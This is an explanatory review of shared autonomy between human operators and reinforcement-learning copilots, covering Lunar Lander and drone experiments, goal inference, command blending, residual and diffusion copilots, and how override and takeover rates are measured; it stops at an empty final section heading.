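# Shared Autonomy Between a Human Operator and a Reinforcement-Learning Agent: Dividing Control, Blocking Risky Actions and Measuring the Human's Workload

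## What shared autonomy is and how the control loop works

In shared autonomy, a person and an automated agent jointly control a machine. It lies between teleoperation, in which a person commands every movement from a distance, and full autonomy, in which a program commands every movement. Engineers have tried it on robot arms, drones, undersea vehicles and cars, usually because the person and the program are each bad at something the other does well. In many recent systems, the program has learned its part by reinforcement learning, which means trying actions and receiving a numerical score.

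A drone-landing experiment shows the parts of a shared-autonomy system. In *Shared Autonomy via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018) asked four people to land a small quadrotor on a square pad within 30 seconds, with its camera facing a particular object: a red chair, a gray chair, some styrofoam boards or a door. Each person knew which object to face but saw only the picture from the drone's camera, which made aiming easy and finding the pad hard. A program sharing the controls received the drone's position, speed, orientation and distance from the pad, but no information about the object. People flying alone rarely reached the pad. With the program's help, they succeeded significantly more often than either did alone, though the pair also crashed more often than the program alone. Reddy and colleagues call the evidence from four people mainly anecdotal.

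The pilot is the human operator, or a simulated stand-in, whose goal the system should serve. The copilot is a learned policy that assists by changing or replacing the pilot's commands. The drone, the room and the pad make up the environment. Arbitration is the rule that turns the two commands into the one action the drone carries out. This study used a crude rule in which the drone obeyed any key the pilot held and otherwise took the action the copilot rated best. The pilots soon learned to turn the drone toward the object first and then leave the flying to the copilot.

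### Reinforcement learning and the Lunar Lander game

The same group ran most of its experiments on Lunar Lander, a simple two-dimensional video game in which the player lands a spacecraft on a pad. Much of the later work also uses it, and it is a convenient example for learning the field's terms.

The *state* describes the situation at one instant. In the standard version documented on Gymnasium's *Lunar Lander* page, it consists of eight numbers: the craft's two coordinates, its two velocities, its angle, its rate of turn, and whether each leg touches the ground. An *action* is a command, such as firing the main engine or a side thruster. After every step the game gives a *reward*, a number that rises as the craft gets closer to the pad and slows down, and falls with tilt and fuel use. A safe landing adds 100 points and a crash subtracts 100. A *policy* is a rule, here usually a neural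 network, that maps observations to actions.

Rewards arrive one step at a time, but a good pilot has to think further ahead than that. Falling freely costs no fuel and looks fine until the ground arrives. The *Q-value* deals with this: it is the total future reward expected after taking a given action in a given state. For a policy that always goes on to choose the best action, it satisfies

$$Q(s,a)=\mathbb{E}\big[r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')\big],$$

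where $r$ is the immediate reward, $s'$ the state that follows, and $\gamma$ a number between 0 and 1 that makes distant rewards count for less. Q-learning starts from poor estimates and, using recorded experience, repeatedly shifts the left side toward the right side. The penalty for a crash spreads backward in this way, first to the moment before impact, then to the moment before that, until "do nothing" has a low Q-value while the craft is still high up and falling too fast. For a copilot the useful thing about Q-values is that they cover every available action, including the one the pilot has just chosen.

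In the standard game, the pad always sits at coordinates (0,0), so an agent can locate it from the craft's own position and doesn't need a pilot. Reddy and colleagues moved the pad to a random horizontal position in each episode and left that position out of the copilot's state. The pilot could see two flags marking the site, but the copilot had to infer its location from the pilot's key presses. They also split the reward into two parts. The first penalised speed and tilt at every step, since those are dangerous wherever the pilot is heading. The second was a large bonus at the end for landing at the intended site, or a large penalty for crashing or flying out of bounds.

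With no pilot giving commands, the trained copilot crashed in only 15.6% of episodes but landed at the right place in just 2.6%, because it could fly but had no information about where to land. The simulated "laggy" pilot had that information but flew poorly. It was a near-optimal player modified to repeat its previous action 85% of the time, as a person with slow reactions might. Adding a copilot raised its landing rate from 15% to 28.7% of episodes and cut its crash rate from 75% to 18.6%. All twelve human volunteers also landed more often and crashed less with the copilot, although the researchers first had to strengthen the lander's legs because the normal game was too hard for people.

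The game takes little compute to run and is easy to reset, which is probably why it has stayed in use. *Proximal State Nudging* (2026) still uses it to compare shared-autonomy methods, with the 2018 copilot among the baselines. Its physics are much simpler than a real robot's, as Reddy and colleagues pointed out at the time.

### One time step

The game runs at 50 steps a second. Suppose the craft is dropping fast and the pad lies to its left. The pilot sees the flags, presses left and leaves the main engine off. The copilot receives the eight numbers of the state $s_t$ followed by the pilot's command $a^h_t$, and its network computes a Q-value for each of the six actions (left, right or no steering, each with the main engine on or off).

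The next step is arbitration. The 2018 rule discards every action whose value falls too far below the best one, then carries out the remaining action most similar to the pilot's. If every action with the main engine off is now too dangerous, three actions remain, and only "left, engine on" has anything in common with the pilot's command. The craft therefore goes left, as the pilot asked, but also fires the main engine, which the pilot did not ask for. The game advances by a fiftieth of a second and issues a reward. The pilot sees the craft moving left and sinking more slowly than expected, and chooses the next command accordingly.

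From the copilot's side, then, the human is one more part of the environment. Tan, Koleczek and colleagues (2021), in *On Optimizing Interventions in Shared Autonomy*, write this out. The copilot's next observation depends on the physics and on what the human does in the new state:

$$\bar T = T(s,a,s')\,\pi_h(s',a^{h\prime}),$$

with $T$ the probability that action $a$ leads from state $s$ to $s'$, and $\pi_h$ the human's policy. The attraction is practical, since any standard reinforcement-learning algorithm can now train the copilot. The price is that the human in this formula reacts to the present state and to nothing else. A pilot who is learning the game, or losing patience with the copilot, does not fit. Reddy and colleagues list the pilot's adaptation to the copilot among their open problems.

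*From Proposal to Execution* (Shekhar, Jeanpierre and Mouaddib, 2026) describes the loop more generally. One party proposes an action, another evaluates it, and a rule determines what the machine does. The evaluation can depend on circumstances, such as how much attention the human has to spare. Plain teleoperation and full autonomy are the special cases with no evaluation step. Either the human or the machine can make the proposal. In Lunar Lander the human does, while in other systems the machine proposes an action and a person authorises it.

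### Why ignoring the pilot makes the pilot worse

Reddy and colleagues had the copilot carry out the acceptable action closest to the pilot's command, rather than always the one with the highest Q-value, because people steer by feedback. They press left, watch what happens, and correct. If the craft regularly does something else, the pilot can no longer tell which part of the movement was theirs, and their next command carries less information. When the goal is hidden from the copilot, this also hurts the copilot's performance, because the pilot's commands are its only evidence of where to go.

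The study they cite for this is indirect support because it is about teaching robots. In *Comparing Human-Centric and Robot-Centric Sampling for Robot Deep Learning from Demonstrations*, Laskey, Chuck and colleagues (2016) had ten people train a robot to separate one object from a cluster. In one condition, participants drove the robot. In the other, they watched it act and afterwards supplied the command it should have used, without seeing that command take effect. With 60 recorded runs, policies from the first condition succeeded 60% of the time and those from the second 40%. Participants had trouble giving corrections after the fact. But the robot's mistakes also led it into awkward positions where the right correction was harder to learn, so lack of feedback may not account for the whole gap.

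Partial control also causes problems. *HG-DAgger* (Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, 2018) studied a driving task in which an older training method, DAgger, used a weighted coin toss at each step to decide whether the human or a partly trained program controlled the car. To a driver, this feels like steering that responds late. Pilots who sense that they have lost authority tend to make stronger inputs, which the automation then counteracts. In the driving experiment, DAgger training became unstable in the later rounds, when the program was in control more of the time. Kelly and colleagues suspect that the perceived lag was the cause, but they did not isolate its effect.

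### Override and takeover

Papers on shared autonomy call many of these events "interventions", but the word has two opposite meanings. For Tan and colleagues, an intervention is any step at which the copilot carries out something other than the pilot's command. They describe setting the permitted rate at 0.1 as the user saying "I do not want to lose control more than 10% of the time". In research on robots that learn from human correction, an intervention is the person overriding the robot. *UniIntervene++* (2026) reports 89.67% average success on five real-world manipulation tasks with 0.77% human intervention, which means that the person rarely took over.

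Two separate words prevent the muddle. In an *override*, the copilot replaces the human's command with its own. In a *takeover*, the human replaces the agent's command with their own. Over an episode of $T$ steps the two rates are

$$\text{override rate}=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbf{1}[a_t\neq a_t^h],\qquad \text{takeover fraction}=\frac{u}{T},$$

where $a_t$ is the action carried out and $u$ is the number of steps the human controls, the definition in *How to Learn from What a Human Would Avoid?* (2026). Take an episode of 1,000 steps. An override rate of 10% means that the pilot's own command goes through on 900 of them. A takeover fraction of 10% means that the human steers for 100. A low override rate therefore signals more human control, and a low takeover fraction signals less human work. A reader who carries one meaning into the other literature will get the conclusion exactly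 backward.

A human can also overrule an agent without steering it, by refusing an action before it happens. A classifier called a blocker automates this by stopping any proposed action that it predicts a human overseer would have stopped.

Neither rate fully shows who was in control. The system in *UniIntervene++* can hand the robot to a trajectory-correction module or a task-specific program as well as to a person, so the human's 0.77% does not mean the learned policy accounted for the other 99.23%. On a ring-moving task, the policy's share rose from 35.78% to 90.51% as the policy improved.

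### Private goals

The drone's copilot did not receive the pilot's goal as input, so more training could not have taught it which of the four objects the pilot had in mind. Without the pilot, it could at best have guessed correctly one time in four. Reddy and colleagues distinguish their work from most learning from human feedback on this basis, because their copilot needs the pilot after training as well as during it. The robot-arm copilot in *Efficient and Reliable Teleoperation through Real-to-Sim-to-Real Shared Autonomy* (2026) also works without being given the goal. At every step, it receives the state and the pilot's command and adds a learned correction to that command.

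In Kelly and colleagues' driving experiments, an expert takes over when the car gets into trouble, steers it back to safety and returns control. The program trains on those recoveries and afterwards drives without the expert. In *I3L*, Ai, Luey and colleagues (2026) apply the method to household jobs such as making microwave popcorn. Over four rounds of correction and retraining on eight tasks, the takeover fraction fell by 69.5%, and the robots' unaided success rose from an average of 25.6% to 93.9%. Reducing the takeover fraction toward zero is a sensible aim for these jobs because everyone agrees on what counts as finishing them, but it would make no sense for the drone.

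Whether the goal is private to the human depends on what the designer puts into the copilot's state. If the state includes the landing pad's coordinates, Lunar Lander becomes an ordinary problem for a solo agent. A person may also remain in the loop because the agent knows the goal but is not yet good enough to reach it. In *SAPS*, Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026) used a robot model that receives its task as a written instruction. The model still failed often when objects were in unfamiliar places, and a person with a gamepad steered it past the difficulty. Better models could remove the need for this kind of help, but the drone pilot would still be needed to supply the private goal.

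### From remote manipulators to robot foundation models

People combined human and machine control long before machine learning was involved. *Shared autonomy via deep reinforcement learning* (Reddy, 2018) traces the idea to Ray Goertz's remote manipulator of 1949, Ralph Mosher's Hardiman exoskeleton of 1969 and Marvin Minsky's call for "telepresence" in 1980. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) reviewed the control of underwater vehicles, including human supervision of partly autonomous ones. The human operator's job remained difficult. A review of the 2015 DARPA Robotics Challenge, which Reddy quotes, called operator errors the biggest enemy of the robots' stability and performance.

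By then researchers were designing systems to infer the pilot's goal. *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization* (Javdani, Srinivasa and Bagnell, 2015) had the robot keep a probability for each possible goal and help before it was sure of any one. Users finished faster and with less input than under a standard method that predicted the goal first, but they were divided over which system they preferred because the faster one gave them somewhat less control. A longer paper, *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming* (Javdani, Admoni and colleagues, 2017), explains that a system that predicts first may not become confident until the user has nearly reached the goal, when there is little left to help with.

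Methods of this kind generally needed a model of the physics, a list of possible goals, and a model of how people behave when pursuing each goal. The learned copilot of 2018 could work without any of these. Later copilots changed how they alter the pilot's commands. *Shared Autonomy in Unprepared Environments*, an overview from a TTIC robotics laboratory in Chicago, describes two approaches. Schaff and Walter (2020) trained a copilot to add small corrections to the pilot's command. Yoneda and colleagues (2023) used a diffusion model, the technique behind many image generators, to pull commands toward examples of good behaviour. The diffusion method needs neither a reward nor a pilot during training.

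Zhou and colleagues' 2026 study used a vision-language-action model, a large pretrained network that turns camera images and a written instruction into arm movements. Thirteen people used it on a real arm to stack cups and to take a pen out of a cup. The model alone succeeded in 8.3% of attempts, and the people alone, by teleoperation, in 34.5%. Success reached 77.4% when the two shared control, with any movement of the gamepad handing control to the person and letting go returning it to the model. The person steered for about 44% of the time. Unlike the 2018 copilot, which took the pilot's command as part of its input, this model never receives the person's command, and arbitration happens outside the network after the model has produced its own action.

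## Inferring the pilot's goal and combining the two commands

In shared autonomy, the pilot's command is both evidence about the pilot's goal and one of the two candidates for the machine's next action. Some systems infer the goal and choose the action separately, using an explicit list of goals with a probability for each. Others use one network trained to do both, without representing the goal.

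### The goal as a hidden variable

Javdani and colleagues modeled shared autonomy as a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard framework for step-by-step decisions in which the decision-maker sees only part of the state. The full state is a pair $(s,g)$, where $s$ is the physical situation and $g$ is the pilot's goal. Actions change $s$, while $g$ stays fixed. The robot observes $s$ and the pilot's command $a^h$ but never $g$.

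A model of the pilot, $\pi_h(a^h\mid s,g)$, links the two. It gives the probability of each command from a person in situation $s$ who wants $g$. Javdani and colleagues used a model in which people mostly choose efficient commands, and a mistake becomes exponentially rarer the more it costs. Bayes' rule then updates the robot's *belief* $b$, meaning its probability for each goal, after every command:

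$$b_{t+1}(g)=\frac{\pi_h(a^h_t\mid s_t,g)\,b_t(g)}{\sum_{g'}\pi_h(a^h_t\mid s_t,g')\,b_t(g')}.$$

Suppose a robot arm faces a cup and a bowl, and each is equally likely to be the target. The person pushes the joystick left. Someone who wanted the cup would do this with probability 0.8, and someone who wanted the bowl with probability 0.3. The probability of the cup becomes

$$\frac{0.8\times0.5}{0.8\times0.5+0.3\times0.5}=\frac{0.40}{0.55}\approx0.73.$$

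A second push with the same likelihoods raises it to $0.64/(0.64+0.09)\approx0.88$, and a third to 0.95.

The second and third steps treat each push as a new decision. A person who holds the stick over for half a second has made one decision, but a controller that reads the stick 50 times a second would count 25 decisions and raise the probability of the cup almost to 1. Systems that use this rule therefore need to damp the updates. *End-to-end Optimization of Belief and Policy Learning in Shared Autonomy Paradigms* (Farhadi, Rabiee and colleagues, 2026) smooths the goal probabilities over time. Its pilot model scores each input by how far its direction and size depart from the ideal for each target. With the paper's settings, an input that points about eight degrees closer to one target than to the other gives roughly the odds in the cup-and-bowl example.

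The model was tuned on 1,968 recorded cursor movements and tested on 194 more. It picked the right target 74.6% of the time a quarter of the way along the path, 91.2% halfway along, and 98.7% at three quarters. A copilot that waited for near-certainty before helping would therefore do nothing for most of the movement.

Javdani and colleagues avoid the wait by choosing the action with the lowest expected cost across all the goals:

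$$a^*=\arg\min_a\sum_g b(g)\,C_g(s,a),$$

where $C_g(s,a)$ is the cost of taking action $a$ now and then finishing the task as if the robot knew the goal to be $g$. If the cup and the bowl both stand at the far end of the table, moving forward lowers the cost for both, and the arm can advance while the probability is still 0.5. The pretence that the goal will be known one step later is what "hindsight optimization" refers to. It makes the sum easy to compute, whereas an exact solution would have to consider everything the robot might learn later. The price is that the formula gives no credit to an action whose only use is to draw out what the person wants.

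All of this depends on having a list of goals and a reasonable model of the pilot. Reddy and colleagues tested how much that knowledge helps in Lunar Lander, with a simulated laggy pilot. One copilot received a Bayesian estimate of the landing site, another received a trained network's prediction of the site, and a third received only the pilot's raw command. The Bayesian version did best, and both estimates beat the raw command. But the laggy pilot is a near-optimal player with slow reactions, so a model of a near-optimal player fits it well. Reddy and colleagues recommend Bayesian inference when an approximately correct model of the pilot exists and the prediction network when one doesn't.

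### Blending and the obstacle problem

In 2013 Anca Dragan and Siddhartha Srinivasa formalised the most direct way to combine two commands, which Zhou and colleagues also use. The machine carries out a weighted average,

$$a=\alpha\,a^r+(1-\alpha)\,a^h,$$

where $a^r$ is the copilot's command and $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, is the assistance weight. At $\alpha=0$ the pilot has full control, and at $\alpha=1$ the copilot does.

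The average of two good commands can be a bad one. If a robot is approaching a post, the pilot might steer left around it (−1) while the copilot steers right (+1). Either command would be safe alone, but with equal weights the result is 0, and the robot drives into the post. Changing the weights helps only if one command overrides the other, and then the system is no longer blending them. Zhou and colleagues list this failure among the limitations of their system.

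That system, SAPS, is a useful test of blending because it keeps the same pretrained robot model and changes only the weight. In every version the model has full control while the person leaves the gamepad alone. Once the person moves it, the takeover rule sets $\alpha$ to 0 and the fixed blend sets it to 0.5. A further version computes the weight from the angle $\theta$ between the two commands:

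$$\alpha=\frac{1}{1+e^{-6\cos\theta}}.$$

The model's command gets a weight of 0.998 when it points in the same direction as the person's, 0.5 when the two are at right angles, and 0.002 when they are opposite. A person who pushes straight against the model therefore gets almost complete control. The gripper needs a separate rule because "open" and "closed" cannot be averaged. When the person toggles it, their choice holds for up to five seconds on the real arm.

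| Who controls the arm | Simulation, 14 people | Real arm, 13 people |
|---|---|---|
| Robot model alone | 8.3% | 8.3% |
| Person alone | 44.0% | 34.5% |
| Fixed blend | 44.0% | 64.3% |
| Angle-based blend | 75.0% | 67.2% |
| Takeover | 65.5% | 77.4% |

In simulation, people did no better with the fixed blend than alone. One of the two tasks required a long push directly against the model, and equal weights make opposite commands cancel. The angle-based rule solves that case but can still send the robot toward the post. If the pilot heads diagonally left and the model diagonally right, their commands are at right angles, the weight is 0.5, and the robot goes straight ahead. Zhou and colleagues compared each rule with the person alone and the model alone, but not with the other rules, so the table is weak evidence that takeover beats angle-based blending on a real arm.

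The benefit of shared control also depends on the operator. In a separate simulated test with changed objects and instructions, an expert succeeded in 98.8% of attempts without help and in 92.6% to 97.4% with shared control. Shared control did save time, cutting successful attempts from 46 seconds to between 11 and 13. One very experienced user with quadriplegia finished faster with shared control in simulation and on the real arm, but still ranked plain teleoperation first in both.

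### Letting the belief set the weight

A fixed weight does not change with how sure the copilot is about the goal. Farhadi and colleagues trained a network to set the weight at every step based on the physical state, the copilot's whole belief over goals, and features of the surroundings such as the distance to an obstacle.

Using the whole belief can give a lower expected loss than using only the most likely goal. In the earlier arm example, the cup has a probability of 0.73 after one push and the bowl has 0.27. Suppose the cup is behind an obstacle, so the ideal assistance weight is 0.9 for the cup and 0.1 for the bowl, and the loss is the squared distance from the ideal. A system that commits to the cup uses 0.9 and has an expected loss of $0.27\times0.8^2\approx0.17$. A system that uses the average weight, about 0.68, has an expected loss of about 0.13. The difference between the two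 losses is the square of the difference between the two weights, so it is zero when all the goals have the same ideal weight.

Farhadi and colleagues present a theorem along these lines, but their formula compares their method's choice with that of a system that knows the true goal, rather than one that commits to its best guess. They also prove that the best weight falls as uncertainty about the goal rises, and increases as the surroundings become tighter. The proof comes close to assuming the second result, because it takes for granted that help becomes more valuable in tight spaces.

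More direct evidence comes from an experiment in which twelve people moved a cursor to targets among obstacles under five arrangements, with 72 trials in each. They succeeded 72.1% of the time without help, 86.8% with a weight set by hand, 89.8% with the 2018 copilot of Reddy and colleagues, 92.5% with IDA, and 98.3% with the belief-based weight. IDA, introduced in *Shared Autonomy with IDA* (2024), is a copilot that overrides selectively. The paper reporting this experiment advertises a 36.3% gain over unassisted control, but that figure is relative and equals 26 percentage points. The belief-based weight averaged 0.28 at the start of a movement and rose to 0.74 as the goal became clearer.

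In this system, the goal estimator and the weight-setting network train together, and rewards for completing the task adjust both. The success rate was 81.5% when the researchers trained the estimator first and then froze it, and 94.9% when they started with the same estimator and kept adjusting it. They found that an estimator trained in isolation could have well-calibrated probabilities and still lead the controller to help at the wrong moments. Training with the task reward seems to carry an equally real risk, because the reshaped probabilities may no longer be accurate estimates of what the person wants. This matters when the interface shows the user the inferred target, as it did in the cursor study.

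Blending also requires a second source of commands, which here was an expert policy that could already steer to any of the listed targets. When the researchers degraded the expert until it succeeded only 63.1% of the time, the combined system still succeeded 90.5% of the time.

### The value-threshold rule

Reddy and colleagues' copilot always carries out one action from the available set instead of averaging the two commands. It chooses that action in three steps.

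First it subtracts the lowest Q-value in the current state from all the others, so that the worst action scores zero:

$$Q'(s,a)=Q(s,a)-\min_{a'}Q(s,a').$$

Then it discards every action that scores less than $(1-\alpha)$ times the best, where $\alpha$ is the tolerance:

$$\text{keep } a \text{ if } Q'(s,a)\ge(1-\alpha)\,Q'(s,a^*).$$

Finally, it carries out the remaining action most similar to the pilot's command, which is the command itself if that has not been ruled out.

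For example, four actions might have Q-values of −10, −4, −1 and 0. Subtracting the lowest value gives scores of 0, 6, 9 and 10. At a tolerance of 0.6, the cutoff is 4, which excludes only the worst action, so a pilot who asks for the action with a Q-value of −4 gets it. At a tolerance of 0.2, the cutoff is 8, which excludes that action too, and the copilot substitutes whichever of the two remaining actions is closer to the pilot's request.

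The symbol $\alpha$ has opposite meanings in different papers. Here it is the tolerance, so every command from the pilot goes through at $\alpha=1$, whereas in the blending formula it is the assistance weight, and setting it to 1 gives the pilot's command no weight. Reddy and colleagues describe their $\alpha$ as the amount of assistance, even though raising it reduces the assistance.

The first step includes a subtraction because Q-values are often negative. If all four values in the example were one point lower, the best would be −1. Without the subtraction, the cutoff would then be 0.4 × −1 = −0.4, which even the best action would not meet. With the subtraction, adding a constant to every value or multiplying them all by the same positive number doesn't change which actions meet the cutoff.

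The cutoff depends on the value of the worst available action, so a given tolerance does not provide a fixed margin of safety. If the −10 in the example were −100, the action worth −4 would pass at a tolerance of 0.2, although it would be no safer than before. If all the values were divided by 100, the choice would barely matter, but the copilot would override the pilot exactly as often as before.

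The network infers the pilot's goal through its Q-values. In training, landings to the left tend to earn the bonus when the pilot has been pressing left, so the network learns to rate leftward actions higher whenever the pilot presses left. It does this without a list of landing sites or a model of the pilot.

### What the 2018 experiments found

Reddy and colleagues tested the rule with several simulated pilots in Lunar Lander. Besides the laggy pilot, they used a "noisy" one that took a random action 30% of the time. The copilot raised its success rate from 15% to 24% and cut its crash rate from 70% to 16%. A "sensor" pilot fired the side thruster toward the pad and ignored gravity, so it crashed every time on its own. With the copilot, it landed correctly in 6% of episodes and crashed in 65%. These success rates are all far below the 72% that an optimal player achieved.

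The best tolerance depended on what the pilot's commands meant. It was about 0.5 for the laggy and noisy pilots, but 0 for the sensor pilot, whose commands indicated where to go and were useless as flying instructions. The benefit of training the copilot with the pilot also depended on what the commands meant. The laggy pilot succeeded 29% of the time with a copilot trained without any pilot and 31% of the time with one trained with the laggy pilot. For the sensor pilot, success rose from 2% with a copilot trained without any pilot to 46% with one trained on the sensor pilot's signals.

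Twelve volunteers then played 30 episodes alone and 30 with a copilot that had been trained without a pilot and then adapted to each person. The researchers set the tolerance at 0.6 while the player was pressing a key and at 0 otherwise, and added a key for deliberately doing nothing. With every player, the pair landed at the right place more often than the copilot alone, but also crashed more often. Both results roughly fit the rule. A tolerance of 0.6 allows actions up to 60% of the way from the best to the worst, and the copilot alone had little reason to attempt a difficult approach because it had no particular pad to aim for. Players found the copilot good at preventing crashes but somewhat inconsistent, and said it steadied the craft too much at the expense of landing.

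The four-person drone study showed the same pattern. Its cruder rule is equivalent to a tolerance of 1 while the pilot holds a key and 0 otherwise. Every action passes at 1 and only the best passes at 0, so the study is evidence for switching control between a person and a learned policy. The evidence for the graded rule with real people comes from the video game.

### Adding a correction to the pilot's command

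The value-threshold rule compares the available actions one by one. It works for six combinations of keys and is awkward for a throttle with a continuous range. Schaff and Walter (2020), in *Residual Policy Learning for Shared Autonomy*, had the copilot add a correction instead:

$$a=a^h+a^r.$$

At each step, the copilot's network receives the state and the pilot's command, and the machine carries out the sum of that command and the network's output. If the pilot sets the main engine to 0.3 and the network outputs 0.4, the engine runs at 0.7.

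The copilot trains on a reward that ignores the goal. It penalises crashing and leaving the area, encourages slow and level flight, and gives nothing for reaching the pad. On its own this would reward a copilot that cancelled every command and kept the craft still. Schaff and Walter therefore asked for the smallest corrections that keep the expected reward $J$ above a threshold $d$:

$$\min_{\pi_r}\ \mathbb{E}\,\|a^r\|\quad\text{subject to}\quad J(\pi_r)>d.$$

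A multiplier $\lambda$ enforces the condition during training. It grows while the reward is below $d$, which puts more weight on safety, and shrinks once the reward exceeds $d$, which puts more weight on keeping the corrections small.

Training the copilot takes about 100 million time steps, too many for a person to sit through. Schaff and Walter therefore recorded novices playing and trained a network to imitate each of them, mistakes included. The copilot practised with these imitations. Alone, the imitation pilots crashed in 99.6% of Lunar Lander episodes. The copilot trained on them cut that to 1.5%, but their landing rate stayed at 0.3%. Copilots trained on artificially noisy or laggy experts could not keep the imitation pilots safe, though the one trained on the noisy expert helped the expert-based pilots most.

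The copilot proved much more useful to real people, who know where they want to go. Sixteen participants landed successfully about 90% of the time with it, even though it had not adapted to any of them. It also helped them fly to floating targets, a task it had never trained on. In a blind comparison with a placebo that left their commands unchanged, participants rated the copilot as more consistent. Schaff and Walter note that 90% is well above what Reddy's volunteers achieved, but the games differed in their controls and in how easily the lander broke.

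A simulated quadrotor was harder. Of 16 participants, 11 crashed significantly less with the copilot and 7 reached the target significantly more often. Participants said the copilot often overrode them to steady the drone, and more attempts ran out of time. In a more extreme case, a differently trained copilot paired with a laggy pilot in simulation reduced crashes from 23.4% to 0.8%, but also reduced successes from 67.6% to 6.0%. The penalty on large corrections was meant to prevent this, but it didn't work with the pilot used to train this copilot.

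### A stand-in built from five minutes of data

The choice of training pilot is the weak point of residual copilots, and *Efficient and Reliable Teleoperation through Real-to-Sim-to-Real Shared Autonomy* is largely about fixing it. The researchers recorded less than five minutes of a person operating a robot arm and built a simulated pilot that replays parts of the recording. It finds recorded moments similar to the present one, picks one at random with a preference for close matches, and replays the next few commands, with occasional smooth disturbances added for variety. Because it replays only what a person did, its commands stay fairly sensible when the copilot pushes the arm somewhere unfamiliar. A network trained to imitate the person from so little data tends to give bad commands there, and the copilot then never succeeds in training.

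The copilot trained with this stand-in in a simulator tuned to match the real arm, and was then used on the real arm without further training. Its formula is $a=a^h\oplus\alpha a^{\text{res}}$, where $\alpha$ has a new meaning, the scale of the correction, and $\oplus$ is used because rotations combine by multiplication. In simulation, the stand-in scored 0.16 alone and 0.81 with the copilot on threading a nut, measured on a scale of progress through the task. A copilot trained on a neural imitation of the operator scored between 0 and 0.02, whichever pilot it assisted.

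On the real arm, twelve novices meshed gears and inserted pegs, and four experienced operators threaded nuts. The copilot raised success rates on all three tasks, by up to 30% for nut threading, and generally reduced the time they took. The operator still controlled the timing of actions. In peg insertion, for instance, the copilot steadied the gripper above the peg, and the operator decided when to grasp.

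The copilot also helped people record better demonstrations for training. The researchers trained one autonomous policy on gear-meshing demonstrations recorded with the copilot, and another on the same number of successful demonstrations recorded without it. The first inserted the gear in 9 of 20 attempts and the second in none. However, the copilot made a simulated expert worse at peg insertion, with a score of 0.93 compared with 0.99 without the copilot. The researchers also assume that people behave the same way with assistance as they did in the five-minute recording, and acknowledge that this may fail as users adapt.

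### Diffusion copilots

*To the Noise and Back* (Yoneda et al., 2023) instead uses a diffusion model, which learns to undo noise. In training, a program adds random noise to actions from good demonstrations in many small steps, and a network learns to reverse those steps given the state. The trained network can then start from pure noise and produce a new action that resembles the demonstrated ones.

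The copilot starts from the pilot's command instead. It adds noise to the command for only some of the steps, and then runs the network backward for the same number. In the usual form of the technique the noisy command is

$$\tilde a=\sqrt{1-\sigma^2}\,a^h+\sigma\varepsilon,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is random noise and $\sigma$ grows from 0 toward 1 with the number of steps. With no noise the pilot's command goes through unchanged. With the full amount, nothing of the command survives and the copilot acts on the demonstrations alone. In between, the noise wipes out fine detail such as a tremor or a slight misjudgement and preserves the broad direction, and the network fills in new detail from the demonstrations. The share of steps, called the forward diffusion ratio, sets the trade-off between fidelity to the pilot and conformity to the demonstrations.

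This handles the post in the robot's path better than averaging does. If the demonstrations pass the post on the left or the right but never go through the middle, the network returns a command to go left or right. A pilot who leans left will usually go left when the noise is light, but with heavy noise the direction becomes closer to random.

The approach depends on having demonstrations of every goal the pilot might have, an assumption that *Generative Modeling Perspective for Control and Reasoning in Robotics* (2024), a thesis that restates the method, makes explicit. If nobody demonstrated landing on the left-hand pad, the copilot will treat an attempt to land there as an error to correct. When the demonstrations do cover every goal, the copilot may steer toward the wrong one. In one of Yoneda's tests, a simulated pilot always wanted to push a block into a green zone, but the demonstrations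 also included pushes into a red one. The copilot was not told the goal and could send the block to the wrong zone, which ended the episode.

In a harsher test, *Efficient and Reliable Teleoperation* paired a simulated expert with a diffusion copilot built from 2,000 successful runs. On nut threading, the expert scored 0.61 alone and 0.28 with the copilot, and it also did slightly worse with the copilot on the other two tasks. The researchers built this copilot as a rival to their own, so a specialist in the method might have got better results. But the result fits how the method works, since noise removes useful precision as readily as error, and nut threading depends mostly on precision.

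The method was also slow, because each action takes many passes through the network. *FlashBack* (Sun, Ji and colleagues, 2025) trains a second network to turn the noisy command into the finished action in one pass, which is fast enough for real-time control. The level of assistance remains adjustable.

The copilot in *DiSCo* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) plans a sequence of actions, whereas Yoneda's corrects a single command. It uses inpainting, an image-editing technique in which a model fills in the missing part of a picture to match the rest. In *DiSCo*, the model starts from the pilot's recent commands and fills in the ones that should follow. This gives the copilot some memory of what the pilot has been doing, which Reddy and colleagues had said their own system lacked. Separate settings control how closely the plan follows the expert demonstrations, how closely it follows the pilot,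 and how responsive the controls feel. The benchmark site Wizwand lists success rates for *DiSCo* of 47.1% on a simulated driving task with four possible destinations, 80% on choosing a block with a robot arm and 42% on a task with drawers. It lists no scores for unassisted pilots, so the figures do not show how much the copilot contributed.

*Assistron* (2026) applies a related idea to large pretrained robot models. Unlike SAPS, it feeds in the person's command while the model generates an action, so the resulting action is likely under the model given both the scene and the command. The robot works alone until it reaches a phase that needs help. In one demonstration, the robot worked alone for more than half the task, and the person stepped in to guide a pen over a red cup and to back the arm away from a drawer.

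### Dividing the controls

Another way to avoid conflict is to give the pilot and the copilot different things to control. In *Stiffness Copilot* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), the person decides where the robot's hand goes and the policy decides how stiffly the arm holds its position. A stiff arm follows commands accurately but hits hard. A one-centimetre error against a rigid surface produces a force of about 30 newtons at the study's high setting of 3,000 newtons per metre, and about 3 newtons at the low setting of 300.

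The policy uses images from a wrist camera to set the arm's stiffness separately for each direction, making the arm soft where the surroundings are rigid. Participants wiped a vase, inserted a peg with 0.3 millimetres of clearance and opened a cabinet door. With the copilot they worked as efficiently as with a constantly stiff arm and about as safely as with a constantly soft one, and they rated it more predictable and controllable than either. The copilot does not need to infer a goal because it never changes where the person has told the hand to go.

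Dividing control this way works less well when the two movements have to be coordinated. *Clinician-AI Collaboration in Endovascular Neurointerventions* (2026) tested robotic navigation through models of blood vessels. In two of its modes, an AI agent controlled either the translation or the rotation of the instrument and the clinician controlled the other, which reduced coordination between the two movements. More autonomy did not consistently improve performance or acceptance. Among the modes that used the AI agent, clinicians ranked full delegation highest, and they particularly valued being able to choose which stretches of the route to hand over. They tended to hand over control near the beginning of the procedure, regardless of the target vessel.

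## Deciding when the copilot may overrule the pilot

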